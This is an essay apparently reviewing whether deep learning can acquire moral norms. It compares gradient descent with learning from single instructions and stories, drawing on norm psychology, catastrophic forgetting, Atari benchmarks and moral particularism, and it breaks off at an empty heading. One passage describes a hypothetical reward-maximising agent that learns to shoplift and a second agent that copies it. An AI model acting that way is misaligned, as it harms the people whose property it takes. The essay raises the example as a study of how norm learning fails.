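# Can Deep Learning Acquire Moral Norms? Statistical Learning Compared with One-Shot Learning from Instruction and Stories

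## Norms and the ways of learning them

Norm learning is how a person or a machine comes to know what a community requires, allows and forbids. Psychologists study it in children, and computer scientists study it because robots and software assistants now work among people who expect them to follow norms. Most current AI systems use deep learning, in which a network of simple processing units improves through a very large number of small corrections, a procedure called gradient descent. Children seem to learn norms differently, since they can sometimes pick up a rule from a single reprimand, instruction or bedtime story and apply it the next day. Some writers infer from this contrast that gradient descent suits perception but not morals.

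Whether deep learning can acquire moral norms depends partly on evidence and partly on what "learning a norm" means. A system that gives correct verdicts on a list of cases may have learned a norm under one definition but not under another that requires understanding.

### What a norm is

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, some action in some context. The instruction is a norm only if enough members of a community follow it and demand that others in the community do the same. A norm's prevalence is how widely people follow it, and its normative demand is how strongly they insist on it.

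A behaviour is a norm only if people in a community commonly do it and demand it of each other. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of anyone else, so it is a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people do it and expect it of each other. Prevalence and demand usually rise and fall together, but when a community's norms change, strong demand sometimes persists after compliance has begun to fall. It is less clear whether a norm also requires punishment. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes norms as a group's rules, typically visible in common behaviour that social sanctions maintain. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition because a community could uphold a norm without ever having to punish anyone.

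A year later Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, wrote the definition in a compact form:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

Here S is the community, C the context and A the action. D specifies whether the action is a duty, a permission or a prohibition, f is the force of the demand, and P is the prevalence. In one version, D ranges from −1 (the strongest prohibitions) through 0 (permissions) to +1 (the strongest duties). Learning a norm then means estimating the demand and the prevalence for a given action, context and community.

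Norms depend on context, prescriptions more so than prohibitions. The same researchers showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked what one is supposed to do there or not allowed to do there. For each of eight scenes, they took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A learner who is told a rule for one place therefore has little reason to apply it elsewhere if it is a prescription, and somewhat more reason if it is a prohibition.

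### Habits, conventions and moral norms

Malle and colleagues use a seaside scene to show why regular behaviour is poor evidence of a norm. In hot weather, many visitors are eating ice cream, and those who still want one queue at the stand. Eating ice cream is a mere regularity, which an observer could predict with high accuracy without knowing anything about people's obligations to each other. In *Normativity*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) distinguish statistical expectations, which concern what people will do, from normative expectations, which concern what they should do. A customer who leaves the stand without buying anything at most surprises onlookers, whereas one who pushes to the front of the queue has done something wrong.

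Queueing is largely a convention, however. If the owner of the stand handed out numbered tickets and let everyone sit on the sand, walking past people who arrived earlier would no longer be wrong. Taking an ice cream out of a stranger's hand would still be wrong whatever the owner announced, and it is just as wrong at the next stand down the coast. A moral norm, in this sense, is one that people think applies regardless of authority or local custom. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since pushing in makes other people wait longer and so is unfair as well as against custom.

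The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel turned this contrast into an experimental test in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, the experimenter describes a transgression, such as pushing a child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, or if it happened in another place or at another time. Children give the moral pattern of answers if they say it is wrong in every case, and the conventional pattern if they stop calling it wrong once the head teacher permits it. By age four, most children respond to the two kinds of transgression in systematically different ways.

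Turiel also held that moral transgressions always concern harm, justice or rights, but this claim is more disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two studies in which Berniūnas and colleagues asked about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Participants called many of these acts harmless but still gave the moral pattern of answers. A study by Royzman, Leeman and Baron supports Turiel's claim. They repeated an experiment about a dinner guest who spits into a glass of water before drinking it, which an earlier researcher had treated as disgusting but harmless. When asked, 71% of participants thought the guest had negatively affected the others at the table. We do not have to settle this dispute if we define moral norms by how they bind and leave their subject matter open.

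The distinction also matters for tests of machines. A language model that treats theft differently from a neutral act may have learned something about morality or something about rule-breaking in general. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) adds control questions that require a judgment about another kind of norm to distinguish these possibilities.

### The evidence a learner has to go on

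Suppose a mother tells her child once, "Don't read other people's letters," and a developer types the same sentence into an assistant program that handles a family's mail. Could the child or the program have learned the norm without being told?

Malle and colleagues sort the evidence for norms into four types: explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and other people's approval or disapproval. Behaviour is weak evidence of prohibitions, because people who comply with one usually do nothing observable. A child could live for years in a house where nobody reads anyone else's mail without noticing it. Consequences are better evidence. Each customer would rather avoid waiting in line, so the fact that they all wait suggests a norm. Disapproval is clearer still, but somebody has to break the norm first, and praise for keeping one is rare.

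Instruction is the most direct evidence of a norm, but it always leaves the context and the action underspecified. The sentence about letters leaves open whether it applies to postcards, text messages, or a letter whose owner has asked to hear it read aloud. The learner has to fill those gaps from other sources.

### Statistical learning and gradient descent

Statistical learning means drawing a rule or category from regularities in examples, using any algorithm. An observer on the beach who counts how many customers queue and how many queue-jumpers get scolded is learning statistically. The counts give rough estimates of prevalence and demand without a neural network. In their 2020 formalisation, Malle and colleagues suggest that a learner could represent each estimate as an interval, which is wide when the evidence is poor.

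Gradient descent is one particular algorithm. A neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), deep learning algorithms adjust these weights when the network makes mistakes in training. For each weight w the adjustment is

w_new = w_old − η · ∂E/∂w

where E is the network's error and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The term ∂E/∂w tells how the error would change if that one weight rose slightly. Imagine a network that must score acts from 0 (fine) to 1 (wrong), and that gives "reading a flatmate's letter" a 0.30 where the correct label is 1. The algorithm works out for every weight which direction would shrink the error, and moves each of them a little that way. The score might now be 0.31. Then the next example arrives. Small steps keep one example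 from wiping out what the earlier ones taught, and they are also the reason why the method consumes so many examples.

Treating "statistical" and "gradient-based" as synonyms causes much confusion. An observer who tallies what people do learns statistically but without gradient descent, so an argument that gradient descent is too slow to learn norms does not apply to that observer. An argument that norms are not regularities at all, because "most people do it" never amounts to "one ought to do it", applies equally to the observer and to a neural network trained by gradient descent.

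Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as using billions or trillions of examples and taking weeks or months of computation. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training the model on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

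The same paper popularized a third route, in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to instructions or examples in its prompt, the text it receives at the moment of use, without changing its weights. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights and related parameters, in three settings. The few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples, the one-shot prompts contained one example and a description of the task, and the zero-shot prompts contained only the description. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% with a zero-shot prompt, 68.0% with a one-shot prompt and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt.

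These labels can confuse anyone who reads about both morals and machines, because their meanings vary. In discussions of how people learn norms, one-shot learning means acquiring a rule from a single example or a single statement. Brown and colleagues call a single statement without a worked example zero-shot. The mother's sentence about letters is therefore one-shot in the broad usage and zero-shot in theirs. In the broad usage, zero-shot learning means handling a new case correctly from a description or prior knowledge, with no example of it. A model would be doing this if it condemned reading a stranger's diary, though nobody had ever given it a case about diaries.

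| Route | What the learner might receive about letters | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Whatever a vast body of text happens to contain on mail and privacy | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Thousands of short cases with the labels "wrong" and "fine" | Yes |
| Few-shot, in the prompt | A few dozen such cases | No |
| One-shot, in the prompt | One case, or the bare sentence "don't read other people's letters" | No |

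As the last column implies, the developer's sentence affects the model's response only if it is included in that prompt, whereas a child may remember the mother's sentence for life.

### One example, on top of how many?

In claims about "learning from one example", the count usually includes only the examples a learner needs for the new norm, not the examples that went into everything it learned before.

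GPT-3 could adapt to a single example because an enormous pretraining run had come first. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge acquired in pretraining. Brown and colleagues were more cautious, and their definitions leave open whether a model learns a new task from scratch when it reads the prompt or recognises a pattern it met in training. If it only recognises patterns, the prompt selects a norm that the weights already encode, and the model learned that norm slowly during pretraining.

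People also rely on earlier learning. A four-year-old who learns the rule about letters from one sentence already knows what letters are, that things belong to people, and that some things are secret. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers once took the poor few-shot performance of older machine learning systems as evidence that people learn fast by building models from prior knowledge, and not by mere pattern recognition. Language models now do very well at few-shot learning, so the ability to learn from a few examples no longer distinguishes people from machines, though the amount and kind of earlier learning might still do so. Comparing the child with an untrained network sets four years of experience against none, but a pretrained language model has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

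### What counts as having acquired a norm

"Acquiring a norm" can mean classifying cases as others would, acting on the norm, or grasping why it holds. A child or an assistant program could succeed at any one of these and fail at the others.

To test classification, an experimenter could ask both learners whether it is acceptable to read each item on the same list: a postcard lying face up on the doormat, a message on a sister's phone, a soldier's letter in a museum case, and a birthday card whose owner has passed it round the table. Each learner only has to judge the cases, and it succeeds if its verdicts match those of most people in the community.

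When the test is action, the child succeeds by walking past a neighbour's open letter in an empty hallway, though curious and unobserved. The assistant succeeds by leaving the daughter's message from her doctor unopened while it searches the family mailbox for a train booking. Malle and colleagues require more than outward conformity. In their terms, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that others follow the instruction and demand that it be followed, and tries to follow it for that reason. A toddler who cannot read leaves every letter alone but does not comply with the norm in this sense. They argue that a machine that merely copies behaviour is in much the same position, because it cannot tell a norm from a habit or a desire and cannot recognise when two norms conflict.

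Some evidence suggests that language models can state a norm yet fail to apply it. *CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning, gives models an explicit order of moral priorities and then a dilemma to which the order applies. Some models broke the order even when they could state the relevant priority. For every model, there were cases that an explicit order failed to correct, at rates from 14.0% to 27.4%. Models followed the order more readily when the harm was caused by pulling a lever than when it required a more direct act, as in a transplant case. The test covers only written answers to dilemmas, so it does not show how often an assistant with access to a real mailbox would break a norm.

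A learner who grasps why the norm holds understands, roughly, that the people who write and receive a letter get to decide who learns its contents, and that reading it without permission takes that decision away from them. A child who understands this can work out what to do about a diary or a test result, which the mother never mentioned, and can see that a paramedic looking for the name of a medicine may read a letter from the hospital. A machine would have to show the same grasp in the pattern of its verdicts as well as in its explanations. Its verdict should change when the owner gives permission, but not when the envelope changes colour. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) aim for something like this in *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. They want the model to understand the considerations well enough to construct the rules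 itself. Philosophers disagree about whether such a pattern would amount to moral understanding.

People, too, can have each kind of success without the others. A child may leave other people's letters alone only because she fears a scolding, without knowing why reading them is wrong. An adult who can fully explain why it is wrong may still read them.

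## The argument that gradient descent suits perception but not morals

The case against learning morals by gradient descent has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, so it needs many examples.
2. Perception supplies them. Photographs of cats are plentiful, people agree about which ones show a cat, and what counts as a cat stays the same from year to year.
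3. Moral life does not supply them. Grave wrongs are rare, mistakes made while learning about them are costly, people dispute the labels, and an argument can lead a community to revise its norms.
4. People learn morals quickly all the same, from instruction and stories.
5. Moral learning therefore needs a mechanism other than gradient descent.

None of the writers discussed below states the whole argument. Cognitive scientists who compare human and machine learning defend premise 1, mostly with examples from vision and video games. Researchers who work on norm-following robots supply much of premise 3, and people who want to teach machines with sentences or stories supply premise 4. Most of them do not draw the conclusion, because they would add to learning from data rather than abandon it.

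### Why the steps are small

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) defend premise 1 at length in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They call neural networks "notoriously data hungry" and find the networks' incremental learning hard to reconcile with much of what people do.

The arithmetic of a single step explains why so many examples are necessary. The simplest possible network is one logistic unit, which multiplies an input x by a weight w and turns the result into a probability:

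p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

Let x be 1 when somebody reads another person's letter, and let p be the probability the unit assigns to the act's being wrong. If the weight starts at 0, p is 50%. The correct label, y, is 1. With the usual error measure for yes-or-no labels, the slope of the error is

∂E/∂w = (p − y)x = (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5

At a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05, and p rises from 50% to about 51%. The steps shrink as p approaches the correct answer, so if the developer keeps repeating the same example, p reaches 90% after about a hundred steps but 99% only after about a thousand.

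A developer could raise the learning rate to 10. The weight would then jump to 5 and p would pass 99% after one example, which looks like one-shot learning. But other cases use the same weight. Suppose the unit has a second input, which is 1 when the owner has given permission, and that earlier training on other acts, such as borrowing a bicycle, has set its weight to −3. Before the jump, the unit gives reading a letter with permission a 5% probability of being wrong. After the jump, the two weights add up to 2 and the probability is 88%, so one example of snooping overrides what the unit had learned about permission. The small step would have moved that probability by less than half a percentage point.

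But small steps alone do not protect old lessons. A thousand small steps on only the forbidden case would bring the first weight to about 4.6 and the probability for the permitted case to about 83%, which is nearly as bad. The unit keeps both lessons only if cases with permission are mixed in, so that the permission weight falls while the first weight rises. Gradient descent therefore needs many examples, both because each one moves the weights only slightly and because each new lesson has to alternate with the old ones.

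### Catastrophic interference and two speeds of memory

In larger networks, researchers call this kind of overwriting catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, contrasts it with how people forget. In one experiment, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and forgot these pairs fairly gradually as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen ran a similar test on a standard neural network, which thoroughly learned the 17 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. When they then trained it on sums with 2, its accuracy on the old sums collapsed.

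The collapse happens because the same weights store all the sums. Developers cannot simply give each case its own weights, because shared weights also let a network generalise. A network with separate weights for letters and diaries could learn about letters without forgetting anything about diaries, but what it learned about letters would not help it learn about diaries.

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain gets around this problem by learning at two speeds. They started from the finding that damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. On their account, a new experience first changes connections in the hippocampus, which learns quickly. The hippocampus then reinstates the memory in the neocortex, the brain's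 folded outer layer, and each reinstatement changes the connections there slightly. Old memories survive the damage because these changes have accumulated in the neocortex. The proposal was based partly on artificial networks, which learn the structure that many items share if they learn each item gradually, interleaved with the others.

On this theory, a child could remember her mother's sentence about other people's letters after hearing it once, while her general sense of what is private changed slowly over the following months. That fits premise 4 and gives some support to the conclusion, since the fast system does something the slow one cannot. But the theory is about memory in general. The same fast system would store where the child left her shoes, so the theory gives no reason to think that morals need it more than other subjects do. The theory also keeps the slow system, which finds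 what many experiences have in common. Not all memory researchers accept the theory.

Interference also depends on what a network has learned beforehand. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1993) describes a remedy by Hetherington, who first trained a network on many items of the same type as those it would later learn one at a time, a small-scale form of pretraining. The logistic unit above is an extreme case because it had learned almost nothing before the example arrived and had only two weights in which to store everything.

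### Data for perception and data for morals

Lake and colleagues give figures that fit premise 2, although they do not contrast perception with morals. The standard collection of handwritten digits contains 60,000 training images, about 6,000 for each digit, and the best networks of the time misread only 0.2% of the test images, close to human accuracy. ImageNet, which is used for object recognition, contains hundreds or thousands of photographs of each kind of object.

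The philosopher Sharadin (2024) compares the two domains in *Morality first?*. A developer can train a network to recognise rights violations in the same way as one that recognises cats, by giving it labelled examples. But a moral dataset would have to represent situations, people, mental states, actions and emotions, with the values of each correctly labelled, and Sharadin doubts that anybody can easily assemble one at the necessary scale.

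Robotics researchers have given other reasons for premise 3. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, discuss reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. In a large environment it has to try a great many actions, and nobody wants a robot to learn by trial and error that it should not stab people. They add that we have norms precisely to spare us such experience. Malle and colleagues make a related point about disapproval. Ideally, a robot would be "raised" in a community where people mostly follow the norms, but it would hear the fewest reprimands there. Developers could let the robot practise in a virtual world, but building a suitable one might be as hard as building in the norms from the start.

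These are good objections to learning by trial and error, but gradient descent does not require it. A network can learn from written descriptions of stabbings without anyone getting hurt. Grave cases are not rare in writing either. Someone who has lived in a quiet town for decades without witnessing a murder can still read about hundreds of them in its library. The rarity and harm of grave wrongs are therefore a much weaker objection to machines that learn from text than to machines that learn only from their own experience.

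Bad examples are harder to avoid. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shop selling a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to an agent. An agent that buys it gains 30. An agent that steals it gains 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the shop catches it. Stealing therefore gains more on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 30%, and an agent that maximises reward will shoplift. A second agent that observes the first and infers what to value from its behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, will learn to shoplift too. A thousand more such observations would only make it more confident. Human teachers can also set bad examples, and someone who learns from a single example has no others to compare it with, so this problem affects one-shot learning at least as much.

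The claim that norms change is awkward for the argument, because others have used it to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, some researchers think that human values are too complex and changeable to program by hand, and that machines should therefore keep learning them from data. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that a machine can also learn explicit norms from what it observes, so it need not depend on a fixed list. Changes in norms do make it difficult to rely on old data. If a community gives up a norm after a public debate, thousands of earlier examples still carry the old label, and a network trained on all of them will tend to favour the majority label.

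The training data for perception is not always good either. Sharadin mentions face-recognition systems that were bad at identifying people who are not white, especially black people, partly because the training photographs were not diverse enough. Some perceptual cases are also rare and serious. A self-driving car must recognise a child lying in the road, and few photographs show one. Lake and colleagues discuss PhysNet, a network that judges from a picture whether a tower of two to four blocks will fall. It did as well as people on photographs of real towers, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn this one judgement.

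So premises 2 and 3 describe a difference of degree between perception and morals. Queueing is a norm with many examples and little dispute, and reading a blurred X-ray is a perceptual task on which experts disagree.

### People learn shapes from one example too

People can learn a new shape from a single example, so learning morals from single examples would not be a reason to think that morals require a special mechanism. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum studied this ability in 2015 with handwritten characters, and Lake and colleagues built on that work the following year. After seeing one unfamiliar character, a person can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, tell it apart from similar ones, draw a new version and break it down into strokes. Given a few related characters, the person can also invent another that would fit in the same alphabet. People can do much the same after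 seeing one picture of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle.

The 2015 work also included a computer model of how people might do this. The model represented each character as a small program for drawing it, a sequence of pen strokes and the relations between them. It learned a character by finding a program that could have produced it. The model made progress on learning from one example, although people still had a much richer set of relations between strokes.

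The contrast between perception and morals appears only if one judges perception by accuracy at the end of training and morals by speed of learning. Both should be judged by the same standard. Networks do well on digits if the standard is final accuracy, and only experiments can show whether they do well on moral cases. If the standard is speed, networks that start from nothing are slower than people at learning digits too.

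People learn some things slowly. Lake and colleagues point out that pupils take far longer to learn about logarithms, gravity or evolution than to learn the meaning of an everyday word. Moral learning probably includes both fast and slow kinds. A four-year-old can learn in a moment not to open other people's letters, but an adult can take years to work out when a promise no longer binds.

What a learner acquires may matter more than how fast it learns. Lake and colleagues distinguish recognising patterns from building a model of what causes them, and one of their examples comes close to morality. One character moves towards a box and another gets in the way. Infants and adults are likely to see the second character as hindering the first, and a system could imitate them by treating anyone who blocks someone as bad. But if the box contains something harmful and the first character does not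 know it, the second is protecting the first. If the first character knows about the danger and wants the box anyway, the second is being paternalistic. A system that relies on the visible movement needs a new exception for each version of the story, whereas one that represents what the characters want and believe can handle them all. Lake and colleagues accept that a network might approximate infants' reasoning after a very large number of examples, but they expect it to have trouble when the setting or the characters' goals change.

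This is a better objection to learning morals from labelled cases than slowness is, because more data would not necessarily fix the problem. Lake and colleagues make the same complaint about networks that judge whether stacked blocks will fall, so the objection is not specific to morals.

### Frostbite, and what has changed since 2016

Lake and colleagues' best-known comparison of learning speeds concerns Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Mnih and colleagues had trained a network called DQN separately on each of 49 Atari games. It reached human level or better on 29 of them, but not on Frostbite. The professional player they compared it with had practised each game for about two hours. DQN had the equivalent of 924 hours, nearly 500 times as much, and training replayed each frame about eight more times. DQN still scored less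 than 10% as much as the professional on Frostbite.

Improved versions of DQN reached 83% and then 96% of the human score, but they learned slowly. After two hours of play, the version that reached 83% still scored below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, then matched or beat the professional's average after at most 15 to 20 minutes of practice.

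The two minutes of video are relevant to premise 3. People who watch an expert avoid the birds in Frostbite can infer that birds are dangerous without ever seeing one kill the player. Someone who obeys a prohibition by just walking past a letter gives an observer no sign of the prohibition. But sometimes people visibly go out of their way to avoid an act, and an observer who considers what they are trying to do can learn the prohibition without seeing anyone break it.

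The Frostbite figures are for systems from 2015 and 2016. In 2021, EfficientZero scored above the human benchmark on the median game in a set of 26 Atari games, after about two hours of play on each. The larger change is that developers now rarely train systems from scratch. DQN began every game with no knowledge of objects, goals or other games, and many readers objected that this made the comparison with people unfair.

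Lake and colleagues answered this objection in the same paper. They agreed that people start with far more knowledge, and argued that machines would therefore need similar knowledge to learn as quickly. They doubted that training ordinary networks on many related tasks would provide it. They also suspected that gradient descent in a network of fixed design might be unable to build the necessary representations from scratch, however much data it had.

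Four years later GPT-3, also a network of fixed design, could adapt to a single example in its prompt. Gradient descent is slow, but it can produce a network that adapts quickly. This is the most direct reply to premise 1, although it leaves open whether such a network has the kind of causal and psychological models that Lake and colleagues had in mind.

### Teaching by instruction and stories

People who hold premise 4 are usually thinking of how children learn. According to Discover magazine, the computer scientist Mark Riedl has been developing a system that learns human morals by reading stories, and he sees a precedent in how children learn from stories. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) presents a system that learns norms from sentences in ordinary language and names stories as a source to explore next.

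The same paper is more cautious about morals, arguing that moral norms must rest on more than empirical facts about what people say and do. A machine that accepts whatever norm it encounters will also accept racial stereotypes and outdated ideas about how men and women should behave. Learning quickly doesn't help, since a fast learner picks up a bad norm from one sentence as easily as a good one.

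Malle and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that explicit instruction in norms seems to be rare. Few laws appear on public signs, and parents may state rules even less often. If so, instruction cannot account for most of what children know about norms, however much they learn from each sentence. Children would have to learn the rest by observing others and generalising, which is statistical learning in the broad sense.

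### Whether morals need another mechanism

Even if all four premises were true, the other mechanism might replace gradient descent, work alongside it, or be something that a network acquires through gradient descent, as GPT-3 acquired the ability to learn from its prompt. The premises do not favour replacement over the other two possibilities.

Lake and colleagues believe that deep learning systems can incorporate the abilities they find missing, such as building causal models and combining familiar parts into new concepts. Arnold and colleagues propose a mixture in which the machine stores norms as explicit logical statements and uses reinforcement learning to choose the actions that best satisfy them. In their example, an agent on a grid of nine squares can finish in either of two corners. One corner is easier to reach, but a single logical statement forbids it. The agent learns to go to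 the other corner without having to enter the forbidden one first. Malle and colleagues also favour a mixture, in which the robot starts with a set of norms, then extends and corrects it by learning.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested a case in which learning from behaviour failed. A simulated robot had to care for a sick person if and only if the person's latest signal had given consent. The signals came only now and then, so the robot had to remember the last one. It learned from examples of correct behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning, but in each of 500 trials it took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of the time steps. The method assumes that the right action depends only on the current situation, and the description of that situation did not include earlier consent. More examples would not have helped, because the robot lacked a memory of that consent. The researchers suggest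 that a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, could provide one, although its workings would be harder to inspect. The failure came from how the system represented the situation, which a network trained by gradient descent might be able to correct.

Burr and Keeling (2018), in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, come closest to connecting Lake and colleagues' criticism with morals. They agree that moral concepts such as blame draw on an understanding of other people's minds, but they question whether moral behaviour always requires a rich internal model. People often rely on quick habits and cues from their surroundings. A friend's frown is a rough sign that a remark was out of place, and someone can obey a law because it is the law, without knowing the reasons for it. If institutions and other people provide some of the guidance,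 a fairly simple learner may behave acceptably in familiar settings.

Burr and Keeling also describe the drawbacks of relying on such habits. They cite research by Joshua Greene in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five by pulling a lever than by using direct physical force, and they report Peter Singer's view that a needy person's distance from us is irrelevant. They suggest that a machine, like a person, should be able to switch between quick responses and slower reasoning with a model. This ability would again be an addition to pattern learning, and they apply it to moral reasoning without claiming that perception works differently.

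Some researchers think that people have a mental system specifically for norms. The psychologist Heyes (2023) calls them "norm psychologists" and says they believe that the processes behind normative behaviour are specific to that domain and genetically inherited. Heyes disagrees, and argues that these processes come more from culture and general-purpose learning. If the norm psychologists are right, the argument's conclusion would have a basis in human biology. That still would not prove that a machine needs such a system, since it might reach the same judgements another way.

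*Do androids dream of being good people?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for quite different reasons. It argues that reasoning about values is "beyond numbers" and involves more than computing. If so, a faster learning algorithm would be no better than gradient descent, because it would still be computing. By contrast, the abstract of a University of Oxford lecture series says that nobody has an ethical algorithm to program into machines, and that systems which learn complex representations have proved more sensitive to the details of a situation than pre-programmed ones.

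Sharadin questions the argument's underlying assumption that a machine could learn moral values as a separate subject. Many developers try to teach machines moral values before any others, a strategy Sharadin calls Morality First. This makes sense only if moral values can be understood apart from other kinds, such as humour, usefulness or truth, and Sharadin thinks they may not be. A joke can become funnier when its target is a bad person and less funny when its target is someone everybody loves, so a learner cannot master humour and then morality, and afterwards separate their effects.

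Still, Sharadin thinks that methods that work for moral values may well fail for other values, whereas a method that works for recognizing cats usually works for dogs and boats too. A machine needs different abilities to detect heat and air pressure, and it may also need different abilities to detect cruelty and beauty. It may be impossible, for example, to properly appreciate the taste of chocolate from a description. The useful boundaries may therefore be between different kinds of value, or between values and everything else, rather than between perception and morals.

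This worsens the shortage of data in premise 3 for anyone training a network on labelled cases. The labels would have to cover every kind of value at once, which Sharadin expects to be far harder than labelling moral values alone. Even getting all the labels right would not determine what to do. A machine might correctly classify a joke as funny, hurtful and politically useful without determining whether anyone should tell it. Sharadin concludes that developers must either settle such trade-offs themselves, and say openly how they did so, or leave them to the system's users.

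## Learning moral categories from many labelled cases

A developer who trains a network on thousands of acts labelled "wrong" or "fine" assumes that the acts under each label have something in common that the network can find. Photographs of cats share shapes and textures, but a forged signature, a slap and a broken promise do not look or sound alike, and the same hand movement can be a theft or the recovery of stolen goods. Some philosophers have concluded that wrong acts share no pattern. Others reply that nobody could have learned the word "wrong" if there were no pattern to learn.

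### Whether wrong acts share a pattern

Particularism is the view that no such pattern exists. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, holds that a feature that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but it may be no reason at all if you discover that he stole it from a library. John McDowell makes a related claim about concepts such as kindness. Kind acts may have nothing in common that someone who lacks the concept could describe.

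In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against particularism from the way people learn moral words. A child hears people call a limited number of acts right or wrong. She then uses the words for new acts, and other people mostly understand her. If the acts she heard about had nothing in common except the word, they would have given her no guidance about new ones. Because she can apply the words to new acts, Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be a pattern in the ordinary, non-moral facts about the acts, however complicated it may be.

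Suppose that whether it is wrong to read a letter depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the owner has agreed, whether somebody's life is at risk, and whether the letter is already public. That makes eight kinds of case. If a teacher labels six of them, there are four ways to label the other two, all consistent with the teacher's labels. The learner has a reason to prefer one of these four only if the labels follow some pattern. With 20 such facts there are 1,048,576 kinds of case, and nobody hears about more than a small fraction of them.

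A particularist who follows McDowell can reply that the child learns by coming to share her elders' concerns, which lets her see the next unkind act as unkind even if unkind acts share no non-moral pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, so she must be responding to something in the non-moral facts. Dancy's position allows for a middle way, in which a learner may pick up resemblances between cases without relying on any principle. Dancy has suggested that neural networks could help to explain how.

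Trained networks bear on this dispute because they compute labels from descriptions. If a network labels new cases correctly, the descriptions must contain a pattern. The network might encode that pattern across billions of weights, in which case particularists could still be right that no list of principles captures it. But words like "stole" and "betrayed" already express some moral judgment, so success on descriptions that contain them is no evidence of a pattern in the non-moral facts.

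### Churchland's prototypes

In *Rules*, the philosopher Churchland argues that moral knowledge consists mainly of trained connections in the brain, and that rules play a much smaller part than most philosophers suppose. Adult chimpanzees scold juveniles that steal food from infants, although they have no language for stating rules. After a stroke, one of Churchland's relatives could no longer produce or understand a sentence, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. Churchland also compares moral skill with skill at basketball, since players need years of practice and an expert cannot make a novice good by telling him what to do.

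Churchland illustrates learning from many cases with a toy network that recognises emotions in faces. Its 4,096 input cells each connect to all 80 cells in the next layer, which makes 327,680 connections. A final layer has five cells, one for each emotion. Training gradually adjusts the connections until the network responds almost only to the mouth and eyebrows. On his account, the brain handles moral situations the same way, by matching each new one to a prototype, a typical case it has built up from many earlier ones.

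In Churchland's main example, a schoolchild sees Johnny quietly reach for a banana in the lunch bag next to Michael. The child takes this for theft and tells Johnny off within a second. But perhaps Michael had stolen the banana earlier and Johnny was only taking it back. We can picture the two prototypes as points in a space where the first axis measures how furtive the act is and the second how likely it is that the taker owns the item. Theft is then at (1, 0) and recovering one's own property at (1, 1). The act as the child first sees it is at about (1, 0.1), much closer to theft. When a classmate says that Michael stole the banana, the case moves to about (1, 0.9), and recovery becomes the nearest prototype.

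Neither prototype has moved. A single sentence can therefore reverse a moral verdict without changing the categories, and some of what looks like very fast moral learning may be this kind of reversal. Churchland thinks moral arguments often work similarly. In the dispute over abortion, each side can cite a rule, but they disagree about whether an early fetus is more like a cluster of cells or a defenceless person.

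If Churchland is right, recognising a theft is much like recognising a sad face, and people learn both slowly. That would undermine the contrast between perception and morals, although it would not show that brains use gradient descent. But the relative he cites as evidence had used language for decades before her stroke, so she may well have acquired her sense of fairness partly from instruction. His account also does not explain how a child can hear a new prohibition once and obey it the next day.

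### What data leave open

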